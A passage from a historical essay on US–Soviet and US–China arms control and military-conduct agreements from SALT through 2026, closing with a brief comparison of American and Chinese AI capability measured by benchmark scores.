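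Some of the evidence for this interpretation comes from people who were trying to win support for the agreements. Kissinger was answering worries about the number of Soviet missiles when he told senators that the Interim Agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. In the same briefing, he also spoke of interdependence for survival, so historians on both sides can quote him. New weapons may similarly have been a concession made to win support from the Pentagon and conservative senators, not the purpose of the talks.

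Private documents are more reliable here, and they mostly support the newer historians. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban on missile defences was probably not in the American interest, because it would help the Soviets retaliate after an American first strike. He feared that a president who expected greater retaliation would be less resolute in a crisis. This reasoning is nearly the opposite of Schelling and Halperin's theory. In August 1971, three months after the compromise, Nixon told Laird and the Joint Chiefs that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves".

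Yet Nixon did not believe he could escape mutual vulnerability. A few weeks before the summit, he remarked that no president could risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn. He seems to have accepted that the vulnerability existed without wanting to make it policy. The newer historians are therefore probably right about American aims, while the older view correctly describes what the ABM Treaty did.

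There is much less evidence about Soviet aims. According to one statement in U.S. Senate hearings of 1971–72, Moscow treated SALT as a contest for unilateral advantage while Americans looked for stability. Green and Maurer say Washington sought such an advantage. Soviet conduct on MIRVs is consistent with the Senate statement, but it would also make sense for a government that only wanted not to remain behind.

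Cameron offers a third interpretation in his 2020 essay. He agrees that Washington wanted a technical lead, partly to convince allies that it would still defend them. But he sees SALT as part of a longer effort by both superpowers to protect their joint dominance. The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made it harder for other countries to acquire nuclear weapons. By the late 1960s, West Germany, France and several East European governments were becoming more independent, and Western voters were tiring of the Cold War's burdens. Agreements between Washington and Moscow helped both governments contain these pressures. Cameron cites the theorist Hedley Bull, who thought at the time that the agreements served a shared interest in preserving the existing distribution of power.

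The ABM Treaty's ban on transferring missile-defence systems to other states fits the argument that the superpowers were protecting their joint dominance. In May 1971 Kissinger worried that too warm an announcement would make Europeans suspect the superpowers of ruling jointly without consulting them. But by preventing nationwide defence, the treaty also left both superpowers more exposed to the small arsenals of China, Britain and France. Safeguard, the American missile-defence system, had originally been meant partly to stop a Chinese attack. Joint dominance therefore explains the 1963 test ban treaty and the 1968 non-proliferation treaty better than it explains the ABM Treaty.

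Parity explains the agreements on some weapons better than on others. The Soviet Union refused to freeze launchers when it was far behind, and agreed once it had drawn level and could keep a lead. It also refused a ban on testing MIRVs, which it had not yet developed. Both cases support the claim that a country trying to catch up resists limits on whatever it lacks. On missile defence, however, the United States was technically ahead and still accepted low, equal limits, because Congress would probably not have funded the use of that lead. In 1972 the two sides had opposite advantages that they could trade, and each also expected to be worse off in some respect if the other kept building.

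### Jackson's demand for equal numbers

The administration foresaw that unequal ceilings would be hard to defend at home. The day before the signing, Marshall Wright, a deputy assistant secretary for congressional relations, warned that only the most sophisticated five per cent of Americans would accept the explanation that the Soviet Union had been building missiles and the United States had not. The rest, he said, would ask why the United States had no programme if it needed one.

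Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured strong defence, got Congress to act on the objection. He had supported Nixon on defence but thought Nixon had given away too much. The Interim Agreement needed a resolution from both houses of Congress, and Jackson added an amendment that asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Congress passed it in September 1972. The amendment was only a request, but a permanent treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate, where Jackson was influential. Nixon even let him choose the Joint Chiefs' representative in the next round of talks.

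Equal totals became the basic American demand when that round began in November 1972, but they were hard to arrange. American officials considered allowing each side about 2,200 launchers and bombers, the American level, or 2,500, the Soviet level. The lower figure would have required only Moscow to make cuts. Kissinger doubted that Congress would pay to build up to the higher one, so the United States might still have had fewer than the Soviet Union even if the limits were equal.

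Kissinger kept looking for another exchange of unequal advantages. In March 1974 he proposed allowing Moscow more launchers in return for fewer missiles with MIRVs, but Brezhnev insisted on equal limits for MIRVs. A briefing on the talks, written later that year and now in the Ford Library, describes how hard it was to decide how many launchers an advantage in MIRVs was worth. In August Kissinger raised the idea again with the new defence secretary, James Schlesinger, who dismissed it. Schlesinger cared less about the number of missiles than about the total payload they could lift, in which the Soviet Union was far ahead.

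In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed at Vladivostok to limit each side to 2,400 launchers and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be missile launchers with MIRVs. Brezhnev also dropped his demand for compensation for American forces in Europe. According to another Ford Library document, the terms rested on "the principle of equality and equal security". Moscow had accepted a limit on launchers only after catching up, and it likewise accepted a limit on MIRVs only after it had begun to deploy its own.

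The outline met Jackson's demand for equal totals, but American critics objected that the Soviet missiles could still lift a much larger payload. The two governments also disagreed about whether a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, had enough range to count, and how to count American cruise missiles. They had not signed a treaty based on the outline when Ford left office.

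## The 1972 and 1973 declarations, and what followed when détente ended

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations on 29 May 1972, three days after the missile agreements, and the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in June 1973. Neither limited any weapons, but Moscow cared about both because the United States was treating the Soviet Union as an equal. Both also rested on the assumption that détente would last. Détente broke down within a few years while the two arsenals stayed roughly level, so the years after 1973 help separate the effects of parity from those of détente.

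### What equality was worth to Moscow

The two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations, Malik and Bush (1972), circulated the Basic Principles in their *Letter Dated 2 June 1972 from the Permanent Representatives*. In the twelve principles, the governments based their relations on "sovereignty, equality, non-interference in internal affairs and mutual advantage". They claimed no special rights in world affairs and would not recognise such a claim by anyone else.

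According to the State Department's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), an internal history, Soviet leaders saw the document as American recognition of their full equality as a superpower. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, called it a "powerful boost to Soviet egos". Soviet leaders also wanted equal treatment in smaller matters. For months they urged Kissinger to visit Moscow secretly before the summit, as he had visited Beijing, and he did so in April 1972.

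The declaration mattered much less to the Americans. When Nixon arrived in Moscow, he had not yet told Secretary of State Rogers that it existed, and a sympathetic Brezhnev arranged to introduce the draft in a way that would not embarrass Nixon. Nixon and Kissinger may have accepted the language on equality because they hoped the Soviets would help the United States leave Vietnam. State Department historians draw this explanation from an interview with Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt.

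American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* dismisses the declaration as a Soviet draft that Washington accepted almost unchanged and that concealed the two countries' conflicts. The claim about Washington's role is too strong, since Kissinger told Chinese diplomats that Washington was insisting on the clause renouncing special rights. The criticism about concealing conflicts is fair, because each government could promise not to seek "unilateral advantage" without having to define it.

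Recognition also hurt Moscow's position in Egypt. The State Department historians think that the declaration, together with a deliberately bland passage on the Middle East in the summit communiqué, strongly influenced President Anwar Sadat's decision to expel Soviet advisers that summer. Sadat's memoirs support this view.

### How Kissinger diluted the 1973 agreement

The second declaration began as a far more ambitious Soviet proposal, made in May 1972, for a treaty in which the two countries would renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Nixon and Kissinger expected this to cause trouble with NATO, which relied on the threat of American nuclear weapons to deter a conventional Soviet attack. They also expected China to see the treaty as leaving Moscow free to use nuclear weapons against everyone else.

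In July 1972 the Americans asked how the treaty would apply in three situations. The Soviet answers are in the State Department's *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*, which Dobrynin handed to Kissinger on 7 September. The Soviets said that if one side attacked the other's allies with conventional weapons, the other side could use nuclear weapons to defend them, but both should keep the nuclear fighting local and do nothing that might make their own countries targets. In a European war, that would have meant sparing Soviet and American territory while nuclear weapons fell on their allies.

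The other two answers were no. Neither power could use nuclear weapons against the other to help a country with which it had no treaty, such as one in the Middle East, or because the other had upset the global balance, for example by sending troops into India. The Soviet leaders argued that the treaty would otherwise be almost pointless. China had no alliance with the United States, so the same rule would have stopped Washington from threatening nuclear retaliation if the Soviet Union attacked China.

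Kissinger did not reject the idea outright, but spent a year turning the treaty into a statement of aims, with drafting help from the British diplomat Thomas Brimelow. According to a White House record, he gave Chinese officials an earlier Soviet draft and the current text on 15 May 1973, with notes on what he had changed. In the Soviet draft, the two countries "solemnly agree to remove the danger of nuclear war", whereas the revised text made removing that danger an objective of their policy.

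Other changes protected third countries. The Soviet draft ruled out nuclear war only between the two powers, and the new one also ruled it out between either of them and any other country. It also tied renouncing nuclear weapons to renouncing force in general. The Soviet draft would have had Washington and Moscow consult whenever relations between other states seemed to risk nuclear conflict. Kissinger narrowed this to cases where either of the two might be drawn into nuclear war, so that they could not claim a general right to manage other countries' disputes.

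Kissinger told the Chinese that the agreement would oblige Moscow to consult before taking military action, and that if Moscow attacked without doing so, Washington would have legal grounds to respond even on behalf of a country that was not its ally. He had good reason to present the text to them as a protection for China, but the changes to it match his account, and he had resisted the Soviet proposal on "provocative" attacks in 1970 for the same reason. During the June 1973 summit, Brezhnev again tried and failed to draw him and Nixon into an implied alliance against China.

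The final *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* has no end date. Article IV requires the two governments to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if a risk of nuclear war arises. Moscow accepted a text without the ban it had asked for, which suggests that it valued a joint declaration with Washington for its own sake. Washington was willing to grant equal status in words but refused to share authority over other countries. In this case the two sides bargained over equal standing, and Moscow did not need it before they could agree.

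### The October 1973 war

The agreement was less than four months old when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The Soviet government had learned of the attack a few days earlier. It flew the families of its advisers out of both countries but did not warn Washington. Once the fighting began, each superpower airlifted weapons to its own side.

The two governments did consult. Kissinger flew to Moscow on 20 October and agreed the terms of a ceasefire, which the United Nations Security Council adopted on 22 October. But fighting continued, and Israeli forces surrounded an Egyptian army east of the Suez Canal. On the evening of 24 October, Brezhnev proposed that the two powers send troops together to enforce the ceasefire. He wrote that if Washington would not, Moscow might have to consider acting alone. American intelligence had already seen Soviet airborne divisions on alert.

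Kissinger and a few other senior officials met at the White House that night, without Nixon. Before answering Brezhnev, they raised American forces around the world, including nuclear forces, to DEFCON 3, well above their normal readiness. In a reply sent in Nixon's name early the next morning, they rejected joint intervention and warned that unilateral Soviet action would violate both the Basic Principles and Article II of the 1973 agreement, in which the two sides renounced the threat or use of force. Brezhnev did not respond with a nuclear alert or send troops. On 25 October the Security Council created a peacekeeping force without soldiers from either superpower, and the crisis passed.

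Neither side behaved as the agreement seemed to require. Moscow gave no warning of a war that might involve both powers, and Washington used a nuclear alert as a signal before it had replied to Brezhnev's letter. The agreement served mainly as a standard by which to accuse the other side, as Kissinger had planned, and he later wrote that it had achieved little. It is hard to credit the agreement with ending the crisis, since both governments already had strong reasons to avoid a war with each other. The naval agreement did better in the same weeks. It specified how captains should manoeuvre near each other, whereas the declaration left each government to decide what restraint meant.

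### Détente fails while the arsenals stay level

Trade was the first part of détente to fail. In October 1972 the two countries signed a trade agreement that promised Soviet goods the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries. But Moscow had put an exit tax on Jewish emigrants that August, and Senator Jackson responded with an amendment that tied the tariffs to freer emigration. Moscow suspended the tax, and Brezhnev told Kissinger in May 1973 that he would try to keep Jewish emigration at about 40,000 a year. Congress still passed the amendment, which became law in January 1975. The Soviet government then refused to bring the trade agreement into force, and emigration fell.

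Angola did more damage to détente. When Portugal gave up the colony in 1975, the Soviet Union armed one side in the civil war and Cuba sent troops to fight for it. Congress refused to fund the opposing side. That December, Kissinger complained that domestic disputes had deprived the United States of both the incentives to moderate Soviet conduct and the means to resist it, as quoted in an essay published by the Hoover Institution, an American research institute. Ronald Reagan, running against President Ford for the Republican nomination, cited Angola as proof that détente benefited only the Soviet Union. Ford stopped using the word "détente" in March 1976.

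Meanwhile, the gap between the arsenals did not widen sharply. The Soviet Union kept its lead in launchers and began to deploy MIRVs, while the United States stayed ahead at sea and in bombers. The Hoover essay puts the American advantage in submarine-launched missiles at five to one in 1977, a figure that must refer to warheads, since the Soviet Union had more launch tubes. It adds that Moscow never came close to being able to prevent American retaliation.

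Pessimistic officials in both countries feared that this parity was slipping away and that their own side was falling behind. Americans still worried that their land-based missiles would not survive a first strike, and Soviet planners had the same worry. American intelligence thought that up to 650 Soviet land-based missiles could survive an American first strike in 1979, but Cameron, drawing on later research in Soviet records, puts the real number closer to 300. The Soviet Union kept about three quarters of its warheads on such missiles, so it had more to lose from such a strike. Parity in the ability to retaliate depended on each side's estimates.

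Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It built on the equal totals agreed at Vladivostok and lowered the ceiling on launchers and bombers from 2,400 to 2,250. Relations were already poor, and the summit made little other progress. In the Senate, critics complained that the treaty did not reduce the Soviet advantage in missile payload. On 12 December NATO decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe, which angered Soviet leaders. At the end of the month Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

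Parity was not sufficient to save SALT II. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the treaty's chances of ratification without changing the nuclear balance, much as the invasion of Czechoslovakia had stopped the first missile talks in 1968. But the treaty might have failed anyway. Ratification needed 67 Senate votes, and many senators had doubts about the nuclear balance itself. The arguments over payload help explain why the treaty was already weak before the invasion.

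The Incidents at Sea agreement outlasted détente. In 1985, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and several years of hostility, the two navies were still meeting every year to review it, and the State Department historians called it the most lasting and useful of the lesser agreements prepared for the 1972 summit. It did not need a Senate vote, and cancelling the meetings would have put American as well as Soviet crews at risk.

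### Agreements return, 1987–1991

Reagan became president in 1981 and opened two sets of negotiations, one on missiles in Europe and the other, the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), on long-range weapons. In late 1983, when the first new American missiles arrived in Europe, the Soviet delegations walked out of both. Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. That November, Reagan and Gorbachev held the first summit since Vienna.

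Agreements followed as relations improved. In December 1987 the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The limit was zero for both, but the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The START negotiations produced a treaty on 31 July 1991, less than five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. It allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under its counting rules.

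Moscow walked out of arms talks in 1983 but signed a treaty in 1987, after the Soviet leadership had changed. The nuclear balance had not changed enough to explain the shift. Gorbachev wanted to reform the economy and thought he had to bring the arms competition under control to do so. In a heated Politburo debate in May 1987, which Cameron quotes, he argued that parity meant having a reliable defence, because an enemy would not attack if it expected unacceptable retaliation. If the two countries started matching rifle for rifle, he said, "then we can forget about building socialism". Gorbachev now took parity to mean an equal ability to retaliate, so he could give up weapons and still maintain it.

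ChinaFile traces some of this change to détente. Contacts in the 1970s raised the standing of Soviet officials who were ready to break with doctrine, and many of them later worked for Gorbachev in the talks with Reagan. If so, détente contributed to agreements a decade after it collapsed, although the need for economic reform would have pushed a new leader toward such agreements anyway.

The balance still mattered in the case of the missiles in Europe. Reagan had proposed the same ban in 1981, when the Soviet Union had such missiles in place and the United States had none. Moscow refused to scrap weapons in exchange for a promise. By 1987 it could trade them for the removal of American missiles. This supports the idea that a government needs something to trade, but the American missiles had begun arriving four years earlier, and Moscow had at first responded by leaving the talks.

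### Whose terms prevailed

*Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron, 2025) examines what the two sides conceded over START. Both said they wanted "strategic stability", meaning that neither would have much reason to strike first. Moscow argued that this required limits on missile defence and on accurate new American weapons. Washington argued that the main danger came from large land-based missiles with many warheads, which their owner might fire early for fear of losing them. Limits on such missiles would have applied to both countries but affected the Soviet Union far more, because in 1980 about 75 per cent of Soviet warheads were on land-based missiles, compared with 24 per cent of American ones.

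The Soviet negotiators understood this. One general told the Americans that they had discovered "a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles". American officials agreed in private. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Reagan in October 1987, "We want to affect their force structure." The table, based on Cameron's study, compares the opening positions with the treaty's terms.

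| Subject | American position, 1985 | Soviet position, 1985 | Treaty and statements, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence and space weapons | No new limits | New limits as a condition of any treaty | No new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Deeper cuts than for other weapons | No special cuts | Soviet force halved, from 308 to 154 |
| Air-launched cruise missiles | Allowed | Banned above 600 km range | Allowed, with many left uncounted |
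| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Banned above 600 km range | Up to 880 nuclear ones each, outside the treaty and without inspection |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Banned | Allowed | Allowed, with up to 1,100 warheads |

Moscow came close to its opening position only on mobile missiles, and even there it had to accept restrictions that made them easier to find. It dropped its condition on missile defence in September 1989, keeping only a unilateral statement that it might leave START if the United States left the ABM Treaty.

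The rules for counting warheads also favoured the United States. An American bomber with cruise missiles counted as carrying 10, although a B-52 could carry 20. Soviet bombers counted as carrying 8 and could hold 16, but Moscow did not expect to build nearly as many missiles for them. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, whatever it carried. An internal Soviet analysis in 1990 estimated that under a nominal limit of 6,000 warheads, the United States could deploy more than 8,300 and the Soviet Union about 7,400. Gorbachev knew the bargaining had been uneven, and complained to the American secretary of state, James Baker, that the American concessions were "just sunflower seeds".

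Comparing opening positions with final terms can exaggerate a victory, because governments often open with demands they expect to drop. The American call to ban mobile missiles was one such demand, since Washington was planning two mobile missiles of its own. The cut in heavy missiles also made sense under Moscow's own definition of stability, because those missiles were accurate, vulnerable and carried ten warheads each. Two months after signing, the United States unilaterally withdrew its nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles from routine service.

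Even so, the private American papers support Cameron's main argument. Officials admitted that mobile missiles were more likely to survive an attack, which by their own theory should have made the missiles stabilising. But they objected to the missiles because the United States could not target them.

In the 1960s, by contrast, Moscow refused any freeze that would preserve American superiority. The Soviet Union was then building quickly and could expect better terms by waiting. By the late 1980s its economy was failing, and waiting would probably have brought worse terms. The direction in which the balance was moving may therefore have mattered more than the balance itself. Soviet decline also makes it harder to identify political relations as the cause, because the same economic trouble made Gorbachev want both better relations and lower military spending.

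On this record, political relations explain the timing of the agreements better than parity does. Launcher parity held through both the stalemate after 1979 and the breakthrough of 1987, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The nuclear balance had more influence on the terms, including which weapons the treaties cut.

### Agreements in bad years

Rivals can sign a new risk-reduction agreement even when relations are bad, though improving an existing link is easier than creating one. On 17 July 1984, less than a year after the Soviet walkout, the two governments agreed to add facsimile transmission to the hotline so that leaders could exchange documents and maps. Like the original hotline, the upgrade required neither side to give up weapons.

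SALT II is harder to fit into the pattern, because it limited weapons. Although the treaty never entered into force, both governments said they would respect its main limits if the other did. Each accused the other of breaches, but the United States did not openly exceed a ceiling until November 1986. Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed as a candidate, but he largely observed it for almost six years as president. He had reason to fear that Moscow would add warheads faster than the United States if the limits lapsed, because Soviet production lines were already running.

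The ABM Treaty also stayed in force throughout these years, although Reagan's plan for a space-based missile defence strained it. Between 1980 and 1986, bad relations did much more to prevent new limits on nuclear weapons than to end existing ones. Staying within an existing limit did not require a Senate vote, a summit or a public show of trust.

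## Military agreements between the United States and China since 1998

The United States has been ahead of China in nuclear weapons and most kinds of naval power for as long as their militaries have negotiated. The two governments have still agreed several times on how their ships and aircraft should behave, while China has refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union made much the same choice in the mid-1960s. But the rules China accepted have held less well than the US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972, and China has repeatedly broken off the meetings that support them when relations worsened.

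### The 1998 maritime agreement

The US and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing on 19 January 1998. The US Navy then had a dozen aircraft carriers and China had none. Relations were recovering from a crisis in 1995–96, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and the United States sent two carrier groups. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article from the winter of 2023–24, American negotiators kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the agreement's title because they did not want to suggest a Cold War relationship.

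The U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* provides for an annual meeting of two to three days, expert working groups, and special meetings if both sides want them. It has no rules on how ships should manoeuvre. Either side can veto an agenda item or leave the agreement on three months' notice. According to Redden and Saunders, the Americans wanted to use the meetings to work out procedures for avoiding collisions, while the Chinese wanted to discuss broader political and military questions.

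The two sides disagreed most about China's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States holds that foreign warships and surveillance aircraft may operate there freely, but China considers American surveillance in the zone hostile and illegal. Chinese vessels confronted the American survey ship *Bowditch* in March 2001 and September 2002. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft, killing the Chinese pilot, and the two militaries suspended contacts for more than a year. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed the survey ship *Impeccable* 75 miles south of the island of Hainan, and a crewman on one of them tried to snag its towed sonar with a grappling hook.

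Redden and Saunders concluded that better rules would not have prevented these incidents, because international conventions already covered most of what happened. They thought China was deliberately ignoring the rules to discourage surveillance by making it riskier. The same two navies treated each other professionally on anti-piracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden, where neither disputed the other's right to be present.

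### The 2014 memoranda

China long opposed more detailed rules because they would imply a hostile relationship like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to U.S. Pacific Command's *US, China Agree on Military Protocols* (2014). By 2014 both governments had accepted that they could not settle their legal dispute, but neither wanted an accident to wreck relations. That August the Pentagon accused Chinese fighters of flying dangerously close to American surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. Military contacts had improved since President Barack Obama and President Xi Jinping met in California in June 2013, but China was enforcing contested claims in the South and East China Seas. By then China had one aircraft carrier and the United States had ten.

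Obama and Xi announced two memoranda in Beijing on 12 November 2014. One covers notifying each other of major military activities, including changes in defence policy, and observing each other's exercises. The other sets rules for ships that meet at sea. Its ban on simulating attacks by aiming guns or fire-control radars comes from the 1972 agreement. In September 2015, a U.S. Department of Defense supplement, *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015), added rules for encounters in the air to the second memorandum.

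China signed the memorandum despite its military weakness, which may have made the agreement more attractive. Zhou (2015), a fellow of the Chinese military's academy, admitted in the commentary *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* that China's forces lagged well behind America's, but thought the memorandum put the two militaries on an equal footing and showed that Washington recognised China's growing strength. The Soviet navy seems to have valued its 1972 agreement for a similar reason.

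Zhou also explained why China might not keep to the rules. American forces regularly conducted reconnaissance off China's coast, but China could not do the same off the continental United States. American officials replied, in effect, that China was welcome to try. Zhou found this hypocritical and insisted that the memorandum would not make American surveillance legitimate. China, unlike the Soviet Union in 1972, had few crews on such patrols, so rules for safe encounters mostly protected American crews.

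The memorandum did not end dangerous encounters. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. In August 2022 China cancelled the annual maritime safety talks because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Thornton wrote in the Stimson Center essay that the meetings had stopped serving their purpose even before such interruptions.

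In November 2023, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts. Risky intercepts by Chinese pilots became less frequent from about then, according to the Pentagon's next annual assessment, as reported by CBS News. Such a quick change suggests that the pilots had been following orders. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to command American forces in the region, had said he believed they were. If he was right, the decline reflected a political decision in Beijing more than anything officers agreed at their meetings.

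Doshi (2020), in *Improving Risk Reduction and Crisis Management in US-China Relations*, judged most US–China arrangements substantially weaker than the US–Soviet ones they copied. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the agreements differ in legal form. The US and Soviet navies signed the 1972 agreement on behalf of their governments, whereas only the defence ministries signed the agreements with China. Chinese leaders have several times ordered their ministry to break off contacts, usually over Taiwan. A stronger legal form might help, but Moscow could also have ordered its navy to skip the annual reviews, and it never did. The Americans caused the one notable delay, of six months in 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany.

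Secrecy also helped the Soviet and American navies. At one review in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. The American and Chinese militaries now often publicise each other's alleged misconduct, which makes such an admission much harder.

Outsiders can judge the notification memorandum less easily because the exchanges are private. American officials had hoped to add a mechanism for announcing missile launches, similar to the notice required by the 1971 accident agreement. The two sides did not add one, but in September 2024 China gave Washington some notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific.

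### The 2015 cyber understanding

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015, both governments promised not to hack to steal trade secrets for the benefit of their companies, or knowingly support such theft. The promise did not cover other spying. They also set up a hotline and regular ministerial talks on cybercrime. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and, before the visit, was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

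There is no agreed measure of the balance in cyber operations. American agencies were probably more capable than Chinese ones, but American companies had more secrets worth stealing, and Washington said it already did not steal for commercial purposes. The 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain therefore required more of China, although its terms were the same for both countries. Beijing seems to have accepted it partly to avoid sanctions during Xi Jinping's state visit that September, so the unequal position gave Washington leverage and did not prevent agreement.

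In 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, a year before the understanding, so the criminal charges or changes within China may have caused much of it. By late 2018, during a trade war, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, which China denied.

### China's refusal of nuclear limits

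On 8 June 2020 the American arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, invited China to join US–Russian talks in Vienna. China declined on 9 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *No Progress Toward Extending New START*. New START was the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. A month later Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said China would be happy to take part "the next day" if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew it would not. The United States then had about 6,000 warheads, including retired ones, and China had roughly 300, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet* reports.

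In 2019, Thomas Countryman, chairman of the Arms Control Association's board, told a congressional subcommittee that applying New START's limit to China would mean either approving a fivefold increase in its arsenal or cutting American and Russian deployments to China's level.

Zhao (2020), in the Carnegie paper *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation*, also argued that Beijing could accept equal limits but Washington could not. Zhao thought unequal limits equally unpromising, mainly because of American missile defence. Chinese officials feared that an American first strike could destroy most of their missiles and that American interceptors could stop the rest. A modest cut in American warheads would not remove that fear. China therefore objected out of concern for its ability to retaliate as well as over unequal numbers.

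Zhao suggested a single limit covering launchers for land-based missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres, submarine missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether or not they carried nuclear weapons. China was ahead in medium-range missiles and the United States in long-range forces, and their combined totals were similar in 2020. Negotiators could have set an equal limit, as Congress had demanded for SALT II, despite the gap in warheads. However, the limit would not have capped warheads, so China could have kept adding them.

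The two governments met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, although their arsenals were still very unequal. China then declined to hold another meeting, and in July 2024 it announced that it had suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The inequality in arsenals cannot explain why China attended in 2023 but refused in 2024. In November 2024, despite the suspension, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

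### A larger arsenal and no New START

China's arsenal has more than doubled since Zhao wrote. The Pentagon estimated in December 2025 that China had warheads numbering in the "low 600s" at the end of 2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030 (Air Force Times, 2025). Production had slowed, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that China was still expanding its lower-yield weapons and its ability to detect an attack and retaliate quickly.

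If the American stockpile is still near the 3,800 active warheads that Zhao cited, the ratio of American to Chinese warheads has fallen from about thirteen to one to about six to one, and would be below four to one in 2030. In long-range warheads, the United States led the Soviet Union by almost seven to one in 1962 and by less than four to one in 1967, the year of the Glassboro summit. The comparison is rough because the Chinese figure includes shorter-range weapons, but it suggests that China now has the same reason to wait that the Soviet Union had in the mid-1960s.

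New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had urged Washington to extend the treaty and make further substantial cuts, to create the conditions for other nuclear powers to join. Washington can now enlarge its deployed force to deter both Russia and China, but an increase would take the force further from the level at which Beijing said it might negotiate.

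Beijing may have become more flexible since. On 19 November 2026 Xi and Presidents Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits. But *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it would engage in arms control. Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States cut 2,000 weapons. Beijing would then be accepting an unequal limit, since the United States would still have well over twice as many warheads as China. Trump was speaking loosely, though, and Xi's published remarks contain no such offer.

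### Military talks resume in 2026

As relations have improved, the United States and China have made faster progress on rules of conduct than on nuclear limits. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications and to sign a memorandum on them (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). A working group met in Washington on 2–3 November to discuss additional channels (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026).

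In the middle of that month, the two sides were still negotiating the memorandum. *The US and China Are Preparing a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents* (Tserkovny, 2026) summarises a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the American administration had slowed the talks. If so, the immediate obstacle was neither military inequality nor Chinese reluctance.

China's nuclear inferiority and its expectation of narrowing the gap seem to have obstructed limits on warheads. They did not prevent China from signing rules on conduct when it was much weaker than it is now. One-sided surveillance made those rules less useful to China, which probably weakened its compliance. Bad relations did the most visible damage to existing agreements, by stopping the meetings where officers could complain about dangerous behaviour. The agreements remained in force, so the meetings could resume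 without a new negotiation.

Better relations have not settled the dispute over American reconnaissance. After a maritime safety meeting in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese military called the exchanges candid and constructive but again condemned American "close-in reconnaissance" in the same statement, CGTN (2026) reported. The two militaries met again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how they had applied the 2014 rules, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

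## The balance between American and Chinese AI in 2026

Analysts can estimate how many warheads the United States and China have, but AI has no comparable unit, so they compare test scores, computing power and the number of people and firms using each country's models. In late 2026 the United States had a large lead in computing power and a small lead in test scores that changed from month to month. China was gaining users quickly, mainly because its models cost less.

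### The gap between the best models

Researchers usually measure the balance by the capability gap, which is how many months one country's best models trail the other's. They test the models on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, and combine each model's results into one score. They then look up when an American model first reached the score of the best Chinese one.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that since 2023 American companies had built every frontier model, meaning a model among the most capable at a given time. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen. For example, V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch's index. That was about the same as o4-mini, a smaller model that the American company OpenAI had released in April. The margin of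 error around V3.2's score runs from about 141 to 147. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored at the bottom of that range, and its o3, released in April, scored near the top. An estimate of the gap could therefore easily be wrong by three months.

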